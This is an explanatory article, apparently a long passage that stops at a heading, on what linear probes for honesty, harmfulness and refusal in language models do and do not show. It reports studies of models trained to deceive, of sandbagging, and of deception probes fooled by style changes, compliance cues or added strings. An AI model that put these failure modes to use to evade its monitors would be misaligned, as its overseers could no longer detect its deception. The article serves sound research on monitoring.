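# Why an accurate probe in one language model does not establish a value representation shared by several

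## What does a probe measure, and what more does a claim about shared values say?

A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict a property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a request is harmful, whether the model is about to refuse it, or whether an answer is honest. A probe needs only a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input, according to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Auditors also value probes because they can detect properties that a model's output does not reveal.

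When a probe does well on its test data, a simple classifier can tell honest answers from dishonest ones in that data using one model's internal activations. This does not establish that the model contains something that stands for honesty, or that other models trained on much the same text contain it too. If both were true, developers could build one honesty monitor and use it everywhere.

### Activations and the linear probe

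A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes an activation, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Researchers usually read activations there because every later layer takes its input from it. In the four base models that Tsatsos examines, each activation in the residual stream has between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. A single prompt produces many activations, so whoever builds a probe has to choose a layer and one or more token positions. Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens of the prompt.

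A linear probe turns an activation h into one number:

score = w·h + b

The vector w has as many entries as h. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by the matching number in w and adds the results, and the constant b shifts every score by the same amount. The vector w picks out a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score records how far h lies along it. Changes to h at right angles to w leave the score unchanged, so the probe ignores almost everything the activation contains. Researchers keep probes this simple on purpose. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) explains that a very flexible classifier may succeed through its own capacity to learn, and its success would then reveal little about the model under study.

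The values of w and b come from labelled examples. For an honesty probe, someone collects answers labelled honest or dishonest, runs them through the model and records the activations. One common method then sets w = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the mean activation for the class the probe should detect and μ₋ is the mean for the other class. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) places the boundary halfway between the two means by setting b = −w·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2. Another common method is logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and searches for the w and b that make the observed labels as probable as possible.

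*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes how subtracting class means and fitting a logistic regression can give different directions from the same data. Suppose that truth lies along one direction, and that a second feature, which varies independently of truth, lies along another direction that is not at right angles to the first. Subtracting the means cancels the second feature and leaves the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts the probe's direction so that variation in the second feature affects the scores less. The tilted probe may well separate the classes better, but it no longer points along the truth direction. The direction that best classifies a property can therefore differ from the direction along which a model encodes it, even when nothing is wrong with the data.

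### AUROC, thresholds and operating points

The running example is an honesty probe with an AUROC of 0.98 in a single model. The probe is meant to detect dishonest answers, so those are the positive examples and should receive higher scores. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

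Imagine a test set with five dishonest answers and ten honest ones:

- Dishonest: 0.9, 1.6, 2.1, 2.7, 3.3
- Honest: −3.1, −2.8, −2.4, −2.0, −1.7, −1.5, −1.1, −0.8, −0.4, 1.2

The dishonest answer scores higher in 49 of the fifty possible pairs of a dishonest and an honest answer. In the remaining pair, the dishonest answer scores 0.9 and the honest one scores 1.2. The AUROC is therefore 49/50, or 0.98.

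Besides ranking answers, a monitor needs a threshold, a score above which it flags an answer. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe flags all five dishonest answers, a true-positive rate of 100%, and one of the ten honest ones, a false-positive rate of 10%. With the threshold raised to 1.4, it no longer flags the honest answer but misses one dishonest answer, so the rates are 80% and 0%. Each pair of rates is an operating point. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the term in this sense and distinguishes it from probability calibration. A probe is calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.9 are positive.

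AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold, so it does not measure how well a probe performs at any particular one. If 2% of honest answers scored above every dishonest one and the other 98% scored below every dishonest one, the AUROC would be 0.98, but the probe would catch no lies at a false-positive rate of 1%. A shift in the scores can also cause errors that AUROC does not reflect. Adding 1.5 to all fifteen scores above, as a change in the model might do, leaves the ranking the same, but the threshold of 0.5 then flags three honest answers instead of one.

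AUROC does not depend on how common the positive class (here, dishonest answers) is, which *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) counts as an advantage when comparing models with different error rates. But the proportion of dishonest answers matters a great deal to someone who has to act on the flags. If 100 of 10,000 answers are dishonest, the threshold that flags 100% of dishonest answers and 10% of honest ones would produce 100 correct flags and 990 false ones.

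### Three things that "honesty" can name

A probe learns from labels, and "honest" can label at least three things: whether a statement is true, whether it agrees with what the model believes, and whether the model intends to mislead. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these. A model is accurate when its belief matches the facts. It lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief, intending the receiver to accept the statement as true.

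| Case | Is the statement true? | Does it match the model's belief? | Is there intent to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model takes Sydney for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" | No | Yes | No |
| The model takes Canberra for the capital and answers "Sydney" to deceive the user | No | No | Yes |
| The model takes Canberra for the capital and writes "Sydney" as a line for an ignorant character in a story | No | No | No |
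| The model takes Sydney for the capital and answers "Canberra" to deceive the user | Yes | No | Yes |
| Asked whether a car has been in an accident, a model that knows of one last year answers "none in the first five years" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers need a definition of belief that they can apply to a machine. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief by its behaviour, as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing presses it to lie, provided that the answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. *Telling FIBS* (2026) also accepts evidence from training, such as good performance on training text that the model could not have learned without internalising the statement. Its target is a statement the model believes false, and its definition expressly leaves out deceptive intent and misleading truths such as the one about the car. *The Singapore Consensus on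 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats honesty as operationally undefined where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true.

The choice of training examples determines which of these senses a probe can learn to detect. If the examples are simple facts that the model knows well, half stated correctly and half incorrectly, then truth and agreement with the model's belief coincide in every example. We therefore can't tell from a high AUROC on such data which of the two the probe detects. We also can't tell whether it detects intent, because nobody in the data is trying to mislead anyone.

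### Four claims of rising strength

The number 0.98 directly supports a detection claim: in this model, the probe's score predicts the label "dishonest" on data like the test data. The evidence comes from examples that were not used to train the probe. The restrictions to this model and to similar data are a necessary part of the claim. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that claims about linear representations are well defined only relative to a model, a location inside it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. A detection claim that specifies all four may be narrow, but it can be enough for a developer who wants to monitor one model on one kind of traffic.

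It takes further evidence to show that the probe detects honesty rather than a spurious correlate, such as the length of an answer or an instruction to lie in the prompt. Higher accuracy on the same data cannot settle this. It can be settled with data in which honesty varies independently of its correlates, or by comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the correlates. *How Language Models Choose Sides* treats an accurate linear direction as the expected result whenever a model produces both of two outcomes, and it uses the accuracy of predictions from surface features, rather than chance, as the baseline. *Excess Separability* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier work on probing that accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control.

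Even a probe that reads honesty may be reading something that the model never uses. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal states that carry information, states that hold it in a form other parts of the system could use, and states that the system actually uses. Linear decoding can provide evidence of the first two but cannot establish the third. An example from *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates the difference. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A traveller navigating by the map uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. Yetman counts an internal state as representing a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables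 robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. He holds that these conditions are jointly sufficient and leaves open whether each is necessary.

To show that the model uses what the probe reads, researchers have to change the activation and check whether behaviour changes in a way that fits the supposed content. An unrelated change in behaviour would be evidence that the activation has an effect, but not that it represents honesty. The claim about use and the claim that the probe reads honesty together make up the structural claim that the model's computation contains a representation of honesty and uses it. A probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence for this. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) criticises the habit in research on vision models of declaring a factor represented whenever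 a linear probe predicts it well. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that, given enough features, even a random, untrained network permits a linear readout of almost any smooth target.

For several models to share a representation of honesty as a value, each must represent honesty in a corresponding form, and that representation must play the same role in each model's behaviour. Suppose researchers train a new probe in each of ten models and reach 0.98 every time. They have ten detection claims, but they have not compared what the probes read. Each model may use different coordinates, so the same activation values need not represent the same thing in two models. Researchers would have to relate the models' activations to one another to show correspondence, and find that matching interventions have matching effects to show a common role. Two models might both track honesty while one uses it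 to decide what to say and the other only to follow which characters in a story are lying.

The word "value" is also ambiguous. A model that represents honesty can tell honest statements from dishonest ones, but it may not tend to prefer the honest ones, since even a skilful liar needs to make that distinction. Philosophers separate representations of how things are from representations of how things should be, and Yetman restricts his account to the former. To show that models share honesty as a value in the ordinary sense, we would have to show that the role their representations have in common includes guiding what they say towards honesty.

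### Related and independently trained models

The ancestry of two models affects how much their agreement proves. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) call two models independent if their training began from separately drawn random weights. Models are related if one is a fine-tuned or pruned version of the other, or if both descend from a common ancestor. By this definition, Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.2-3B are related despite their different sizes, because Meta pruned the larger model to obtain starting weights for the smaller.

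It is easy to misclassify the lineage of a model trained by distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another, called its teacher. DeepSeek made one of the models in Tsatsos's study by training Llama-3.1-8B further on text from its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The resulting model descends from Llama because it started with Llama's weights. Its only link to DeepSeek-R1 is that text, and Zhu and colleagues count a model as independent of its teacher in such a case.

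If an honesty probe works in both a base model and its fine-tuned descendant, inheritance is enough to explain it, because the descendant started with the same weights and fine-tuning may have left the relevant ones largely unchanged. Such a probe would be useful to a company maintaining a single family of models. Agreement between independently trained models would be more surprising and would be stronger evidence of a shared representation, since they have no inherited weights in common. But independently initialised models can still be trained on the same data, so they could share either a representation of honesty or a spurious correlate that both learned from the same text.

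## How can a probe be accurate without reading the property it is named for?

A fitting method finds the weights that best predict the labels. It has no access to what the labels mean, so it uses every feature of the activations that helps, including spurious correlates. If all the dishonest answers in the training data follow an instruction to lie, a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. Test examples usually come from the same source and contain the same pattern, so a high score on them does not reveal the problem.

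### A worked example with two features

Suppose a model's activations contain two features that matter to an honesty probe. The feature x₁ is dishonesty itself, and x₂ is a correlate, such as how strongly the prompt pushes the model to lie. Within both the dishonest and the honest answers, the features are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. On average, dishonest answers are 1 higher than honest ones on x₁ and 3 higher on x₂.

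Under these assumptions, the best linear probe weights each feature by the distance between its class means, so that score = x₁ + 3x₂, leaving out the constant b. Subtracting the class means gives these weights directly, and logistic regression approaches them as the data grow. The AUROC follows in three steps:

1. The average scores of the two classes differ by 1×1 + 3×3 = 10.
2. Within each class, the score has a variance of 1²×1 + 3²×1 = 10. If we draw one dishonest and one honest answer at random, the difference between their scores has a variance of 10 + 10 = 20, and so a standard deviation of about 4.47.
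3. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(10/4.47) = Φ(2.24), or about 0.99. Φ(z) stands for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

If we apply the probe with the same weights to new data in which x₁ behaves as before but x₂ does not, the standard deviation stays at 4.47 and only the distance between the average scores changes.

| What the correlate does in the new data | Distance between average scores | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of x₁ alone |
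|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the classes by 3, as in training | 1 + 9 = 10 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Carries no information | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Separates the classes by 3 in the opposite direction | 1 − 9 = −8 | 0.04 | 0.76 |

The probe reads dishonesty a little, but this barely improves its score. The correlate alone would give an AUROC of 0.983, and adding x₁ raises it only to 0.987. A probe that read only x₁ would reach 0.76 on all three kinds of data, but a developer who chose between the two probes by their scores on the original test set would discard it.

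In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how accurate a probe can be when it relies on correlates of a concept. They studied ResNet50, a network that classifies images. For a concept such as "horse", they trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then trained a second probe whose positive examples were horse-free images that the first had wrongly flagged, so none of its training images contained a horse. Across 148 concepts, these second probes detected the real concept with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Their directions were also similar to those of the ordinary probes, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The similarity between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", two concepts that share a setting, was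 only 0.44. ResNet50 is not a language model, but the probes were fitted with logistic regression, as most honesty probes are.

### Labels that coincide completely

In the worked example, some dishonest answers come with little pressure to lie, so a very large and careful analysis could still tell the two features apart. Sometimes, though, another label agrees with the intended one on every training example, so no analysis of those data can separate them. Jayabahu (2026) calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a small game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

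In each round of the game, the system prompt (the developer's instructions that precede the conversation) states a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then asks for the bit, claiming to be an ally or a rival. The game prescribes that the model tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu fitted a probe on the rounds with allies to predict the true bit. In those rounds, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted to predict the prescribed answer would have the same training data and the same weights. In the rounds with rivals, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer is one minus its AUROC for the true bit.

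One of the models was a Gemma-2-9B that Jayabahu had trained by reinforcement learning until it answered falsely in every test round with a rival. At the final layer, the ally-fitted probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit across three training runs. The bit was still linearly readable, since a probe fitted to predict it on rounds with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations. Someone who took the ally-fitted probe for a truth probe might therefore wrongly conclude that training had removed the bit from the activations. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. And because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. The result shows that a linear probe can recover the bit, but not whether the model believes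 or uses it.

A probe fitted to aliased labels can still succeed. Two other models in the study, a Llama-8B and a Mistral-7B, learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, yet their ally-fitted probes still ranked the true bit well, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. But nobody could have predicted these outcomes from the ally rounds. Jayabahu also gave Llama-3.1-8B various instructions to deceive rivals and compared two probes under one of them. One probe was fitted to ally rounds under that instruction and the other to ally rounds under a reference instruction. Both classified held-out ally rounds perfectly, but on the same rival rounds one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. A developer with labelled examples only from cooperative conversations would have had no grounds for choosing between them.

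### What deception probes learn from their training data

Several tests of honesty monitoring concern a set of probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025 for Llama-3.3-70B. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. One uses true scientific statements, each presented once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. A logistic regression learns to distinguish the two conditions using the activations at each token of the statement except the last five, where the statement could still turn out true or false. The other version uses short role-play scenarios in which a character has an incentive either to tell the truth or to deceive someone, and the label records what the model did.

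Jayabahu cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for these probes on held-out tests of strategic deception. This is evidence that they generalise well beyond their training data, because strategic deception is much more elaborate than completing a sentence after an instruction. But in the version of the training set that uses scientific statements, both classes contain the same true sentences and differ only in the instruction. That version contains no lies, so its labels cannot distinguish being dishonest from being instructed to be dishonest.

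Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested both versions of the probe on answers that share surface features with deception but do not mislead anyone. In these answers, the model is openly sarcastic, plays "wrong answers only", or acts the part of a liar from a script. The probes flagged between 87% and 100% of them as deceptive. They did better when the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line for a user, flagging fewer than 36%. When a medieval peasant sincerely states what people then believed, the role-play probe flagged 96% of answers and the instruction probe 4%. Falsehood in the text therefore cannot fully explain the results, and neither can deceptive wording, since a translated lie is still a lie in content; the framing of the task evidently matters a great deal. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two probes and do not extend it to other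 training data or models.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tests more directly whether a probe detects the instruction to lie. Kumar trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The main dataset pairs 1,000 factual questions with a system prompt that asks for either an honest answer or a deliberately false one, and the best probe for each model had an AUROC of at least 0.998. In 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, however, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction. A probe that detected false answers should have scored worse on these cases. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.998 on the cases without a successful lie and 1.000 on those with one. The 4-billion-parameter model showed no meaningful difference either. Kumar concludes that the probes detect that the model is working under a deceptive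 prompt. The results would be the same whether the probes detected an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out or only a record of what the prompt asked for.

### Role-play and the pull of compliance

Von Klinski and colleagues extended the testing to eight probes from earlier work by several research groups. They had three models answer factual questions in 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The models also answered each question as an ordinary assistant. After checking by hand, they had 8,916 responses. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, even if the answer fits the persona. They defend this broad definition on the ground that a user receives the same false information either way.

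In the simplest version of the test, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt. Most of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B, but a probe could achieve this by telling the prompts apart. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the persona prompt, which removes that clue. Under this prompt, the true answer is less likely than the false one and disobeys the prompt, so a probe that tracked likelihood or obedience would tend to favor the false answer.

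They also built tests for individual correlates. In the compliance test, the model must answer a simple question, such as "What is 7+6?", in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, while a wrong answer, 11, appears in square brackets, which follows it. A probe for truth should ignore the brackets. The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B. True answers are the positive examples, so an AUROC near 0 means that the probe ranks false answers above true ones.

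| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with an incentive to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply when asked "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
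| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Similar statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes ranked the answers backwards in the compliance test. The exception, a probe built from the single question "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956 on that test but 0.196 on the simplest persona test. These results resemble the last row of the worked example, where the correlate reverses and outweighs the property. Models learn in training both to follow instructions and to tell the truth, so true answers are usually compliant too, and a probe can fit ordinary training data without separating the two.

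The fourth row of the table shows how hard it is to diagnose a probe from one test. That probe was trained on nearly 130,000 replies in which the prompt gave no clue to the label. It kept its AUROC of about 0.90 when the persona prompt was the same for both answers, even though the true answers in that test were the disobedient ones. But it failed almost completely on the formatting task. The model's activations may differ substantially between disobeying a persona and using the wrong brackets, so "compliance" may be too broad a name for the correlate.

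### When the kind of deception changes

A probe may also fail because "deception" covers behaviours that a model represents in different ways. Kumar trained separate probes on instructed lying, on role-play and on statements that contradict the model's estimated belief. In the 27-billion-parameter model, each had an AUROC of 1.00 on its own kind of data, but the instruction probe scored 0.147 on contradicted beliefs and 0.460 on role-play. Retraining the probes at the best layer for the target data did not help on average, so Kumar attributes the failures to different forms of deception lying along different directions. The failures could also come from correlates specific to each dataset. A reversal as strong as 0.147 would be odd if the directions were unrelated, because unrelated directions should give about 0.5.

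An independent test of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' datasets on five open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, found a similar reversal. Probes trained on role-play had AUROCs of only 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The average AUROC across all pairs of different training and test datasets was 0.468, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples of the same kind. The role-play data consist of free dialogue and the sandbagging data of multiple-choice answers, so the format changed along with the kind of deception. The small models were also given responses written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so the test does not show how the probes would perform on lies the small models wrote themselves.

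The exact numbers depend on how researchers build the probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, the independent test gave 0.157 from role-play to sandbagging, using a layer a little over a quarter of the way through the network. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested the same transfer in the same model at layer 15, near the middle, and obtained 0.606. To check whether the activations lacked the information the probe needed, they kept the 100 directions along which the role-play activations vary most and trained a probe on each target dataset within those directions. These probes had AUROCs between 0.869 and 0.950, so the information was present.

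Yoo and Skapars then looked for a small set of those directions that would let a probe trained on role-play work elsewhere. When they used labelled sandbagging examples to guide the choice, the role-play probe reached an AUROC of 0.832 on sandbagging with about 14 of the 100 directions. The activations of the role-play data therefore contained features that transfer, but an ordinary probe gave more weight to others. When a language model instead chose directions from descriptions of what they seemed to encode, without any sandbagging data, the AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662. The same method raised it from 0.706 to 0.881 on a dataset about concealed insider trading. A developer who has no examples of a behaviour may therefore be unable to find a transferable direction even when one exists.

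More flexible classifiers have not solved the problem either. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested several kinds of probe on four kinds of lie by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. At a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.84 when the model tried to convince a user of something false about itself, and 0.13 when it denied having hazardous knowledge. A classifier that could also use products of pairs of features had AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.12. New probes trained within each dataset scored between 0.82 and 1.00, but they used activations from after a follow-up question about deception, so the comparison is less direct. These results would be expected if the labelled data, more than the form of the classifier, determine which features a probe relies on.

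### Harmful wording, harmful requests and refusals

Probes for harmful requests face a similar problem, and their names do not distinguish between three properties. A prompt can sound harmful, as "How to kill a Python process" does, even though it only asks how to stop a computer program. A prompt can be harmful because a good answer would help someone do damage, even if the prompt's wording is innocuous. And a prompt can be one that a given model will refuse. The first two properties depend on the prompt and its likely use, but refusal also depends on the model, which may refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones. To train a probe for refusal, researchers therefore need labels from the model's own responses rather than people's judgments of which prompts are harmful.

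In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes trained on prompts labelled harmful or harmless, in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes were linear or similarly simple classifiers on the activation at the prompt's last token. Their accuracy was consistently above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but fell sharply on unfamiliar datasets. A probe for Llama-3.1-70B that was 99.4% accurate on familiar data flagged only 0.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. It flagged 5.4% of the harmless instructions in another new dataset, so at that threshold it was more likely to flag a harmless instruction than a harmful request. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at one threshold and not AUROC, so part of the loss may come from shifted scores that a new threshold could correct.

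They then trained a text-only classifier, naive Bayes, on word counts instead of the language model's activations. It uses the frequencies of single words and short word sequences in each class, without representing what a request means. On the familiar data, its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most combinations of datasets. If a probe performs only slightly better than this, its accuracy does not show that it reads harmfulness. The result also does not prove that the probe uses the same words, since two classifiers can reach the same answers in different ways.

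To find out what the probes relied on, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A detector of harmfulness should classify these prompts as harmless, but the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them as harmful. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmless prompts to change their form, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. This ties the errors to the phrasing and makes it less likely that the models had simply misprocessed the replaced words. The probes also responded to individual words, raising false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as the one about the Python process.

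A monitor may have to anticipate what a model is about to do. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of an unsafe response that the researchers had begun for the model. The probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. Their best AUROC for predicting the model's later behaviour was 0.801, and their accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers trained a probe in one subject area and tested it in another, it gave no gain in five of six pairings.

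In an experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one direction separated the activations of a fine-tuned version from those of the original model with an AUROC of 1.000. As a warning of unsafe behaviour, the same direction raised no alarm at the chosen threshold in any of 342 cases in which the model went on to continue an unsafe response. The direction distinguished the two versions of the model but did not predict this particular action.

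### What the controls can exclude

Researchers can check an accurate probe in several ways, each of which guards against a different mistake. In a control task, they keep the inputs but replace the real labels with arbitrary ones, then train the same kind of probe. For a task about words, they might assign each word an arbitrary category that stays the same in training and testing. Yoo and Skapars trace the concern to Hewitt and Liang, who argued in 2019 that a probe may learn a task on its own when the model does not already represent the property. This risk is considerable when activations have many dimensions and there are few examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that logistic regression perfectly separated their 100 training images for all 148 concepts.

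If a probe does far better on the real labels than on randomly assigned ones, its capacity to memorise is unlikely to explain its success. But a probe that reads a spurious correlate can also pass this control easily. In the worked example, pressure to lie accompanies dishonesty in new examples from the same source, so the probe still scores 0.99 on them, while a linear probe for randomly assigned labels would stay near 0.5. The large difference shows only that the activations contain something that correlates with the label.

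A text-only baseline is a classifier that receives words instead of activations. If it performs as well as the probe, the test gives no evidence that the probe reads anything deeper than the wording. If it performs much worse, the wording it received cannot explain the probe's success, at least not through features as simple as word counts. The choice of text therefore matters. In Kumar's study, a text-only classifier had an AUROC between about 0.48 and 0.56, close to chance, while the probes scored almost 1. But the system prompts differed according to the label, so a classifier given those prompts could have succeeded without the answer. The baseline rules out simple clues in the text it received, but the probes may still have detected the instruction to lie, an explanation that the cases of failed lying support.

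Sometimes researchers can measure a suspected correlate and remove its contribution. Kumar tested whether the probes might be detecting uncertainty, since earlier work had found that models are less certain of their next word when they lie. Kumar subtracted the part of the signal that uncertainty could predict, and the AUROC fell by at most 0.004 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is good evidence that the probes weren't just detecting uncertainty, but it doesn't rule out a correlate that nobody has measured.

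Decorrelated labels are a stronger check because they change the data so that the property and the correlate no longer vary together. Researchers can do this in the test set, as in the task with the brackets, or in the training set. If the correlate in the worked example no longer differs between the classes in training, the best weights become 1 for the property and 0 for the correlate, and the probe has an AUROC of 0.76 however the correlate varies in later data. On the original test set, its AUROC is 0.23 lower than before, even though the probe has improved.

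The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues, in the last row of their results above, applies this idea to training. They added questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer, and labelled both possible answers as correct or incorrect. The true answers in these examples went against the system prompt and were very unlikely, so the probe could not substitute compliance or likelihood for truth. The researchers point out that its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, because they designed the training data with compliance in mind. The AUROC of 0.976 on the personas is more informative, since no personas of that kind appeared in training.

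It is unclear which sense of honesty even this probe detects. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the ordinary assistant answered incorrectly, so the truth and the assistant's belief coincide in the rest. Their tests also contain no misleading truths. And a probe can pass every test its designers thought of and still depend on something else. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that uses the question "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three tests for individual correlates, but had an AUROC of 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. The probe must depend on at least one more correlate, which the researchers have not identified.

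### Monitoring through a correlate

A probe needs only a reliable correlate to detect dishonesty, so a developer might reply that none of this matters for a monitor. A smoke alarm detects particles, not fire, and people install it because the two usually occur together. In the worked example, the probe that relies on the correlate has an AUROC of 0.99 while the correlation holds, and the probe that reads only dishonesty has 0.76. If these are the only options and the traffic resembles the training data, the developer should use the first probe.

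Kumar makes a version of this case for the probes that respond to deceptive prompts. These probes cannot distinguish a successful lie from a failed one, but they could still alert an operator that a model has been told to deceive, even when its answer happens to be correct. In some deployments that may be the more useful warning. Earlier comparisons with text-only monitors also give some support to using probes in practice. *Telling FIBS* reports that probes did as well or better on several tasks, including detecting models that lie in response to unsafe requests, although access to activations did not help an AI agent audit other models for misalignment.

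More varied training data can also make the correlates a probe relies on less fragile. Kumar asked the Gemma models to answer in eight styles, such as those of a pirate, a robot and a sarcastic speaker. The probe for the 27-billion-parameter model, trained on plain answers, fell from 0.993 to an average of 0.485. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, where the new probe averaged 0.983. The new probe also used a different layer, at which a probe trained only on plain answers already averaged 0.921 on the four unseen styles. The fair estimate of the gain from varied data is therefore the increase from 0.921 to 0.983. The 4-billion-parameter model showed a similar gain, from 0.916 to 0.979. This is still a substantial reduction in ranking errors, and it requires only generating answers in a few more styles. But all the data in this experiment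 relied on instructions to lie, so greater variety may have produced a more robust detector of those instructions.

Whether a developer can rely on a correlate therefore depends on what could break its link to the property. A user can break that link by accident, by asking for a reply in the voice of a pirate, and an attacker can break it deliberately. Kumar cites earlier work in which added strings of text reduced the share of cases that probes caught to almost zero. If words alone predict the label about as well as the activations do, as in Wang and colleagues' data, the developer also needs a reason to use a probe instead of a word-count classifier, which takes less compute and does not depend on any one model. The most serious gap is that a probe may miss a model that starts to deceive people without being instructed to. Kumar describes such spontaneous, strategic deception as the kind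 most relevant to AI safety, but the probes in that study appear to detect the instruction, which would be absent in this case.

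## Does changing behaviour along a direction show that the model represents the value?

An accurate probe may detect information that the model never uses. Researchers test for this with interventions, in which they change an activation and observe what the model then does. The prompt is the same with and without the change, so its topic, wording and instructions cannot explain a difference in behaviour, as they can explain a probe's accuracy in a test of prediction.

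Showing what a direction represents is harder than showing that it affects behaviour. Much of the evidence on this question concerns refusal, which is easy to produce and recognise.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Let r be a direction of length 1 and h an activation. Researchers commonly make one of two changes:

adding: h′ = h + αr

removing: h′ = h − (r·h)r

α sets how strongly the activation is pushed along r, and r·h measures how far the activation lies along r. If r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then r·h = 2, and removing the direction from h leaves (0.8, −0.6). The new activation has no component along r, and its component at right angles to r is unchanged.

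If adding a direction makes a model refuse requests it would otherwise answer, the direction is sufficient for refusal under those conditions. If removing the direction stops the model from refusing, the direction is necessary.

A test of sufficiency can mislead because steering a model strongly may damage it. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, steered a version of Llama-3.1-8B along its refusal direction and gave it multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and biology. The model's accuracy fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at a strength of 5, and to zero at 10. A model damaged this way may fail to help with a harmful request only because it can no longer write a coherent answer. Researchers therefore need to check abilities that the direction should not affect.

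If we remove a direction to test whether a behaviour depends on it, the behaviour can survive even when the model does use that direction. Other components may compensate, or a second direction may have the same effect. The behaviour's survival is therefore weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the direction than its disappearance would be that the model does.

### One recipe in thirteen models

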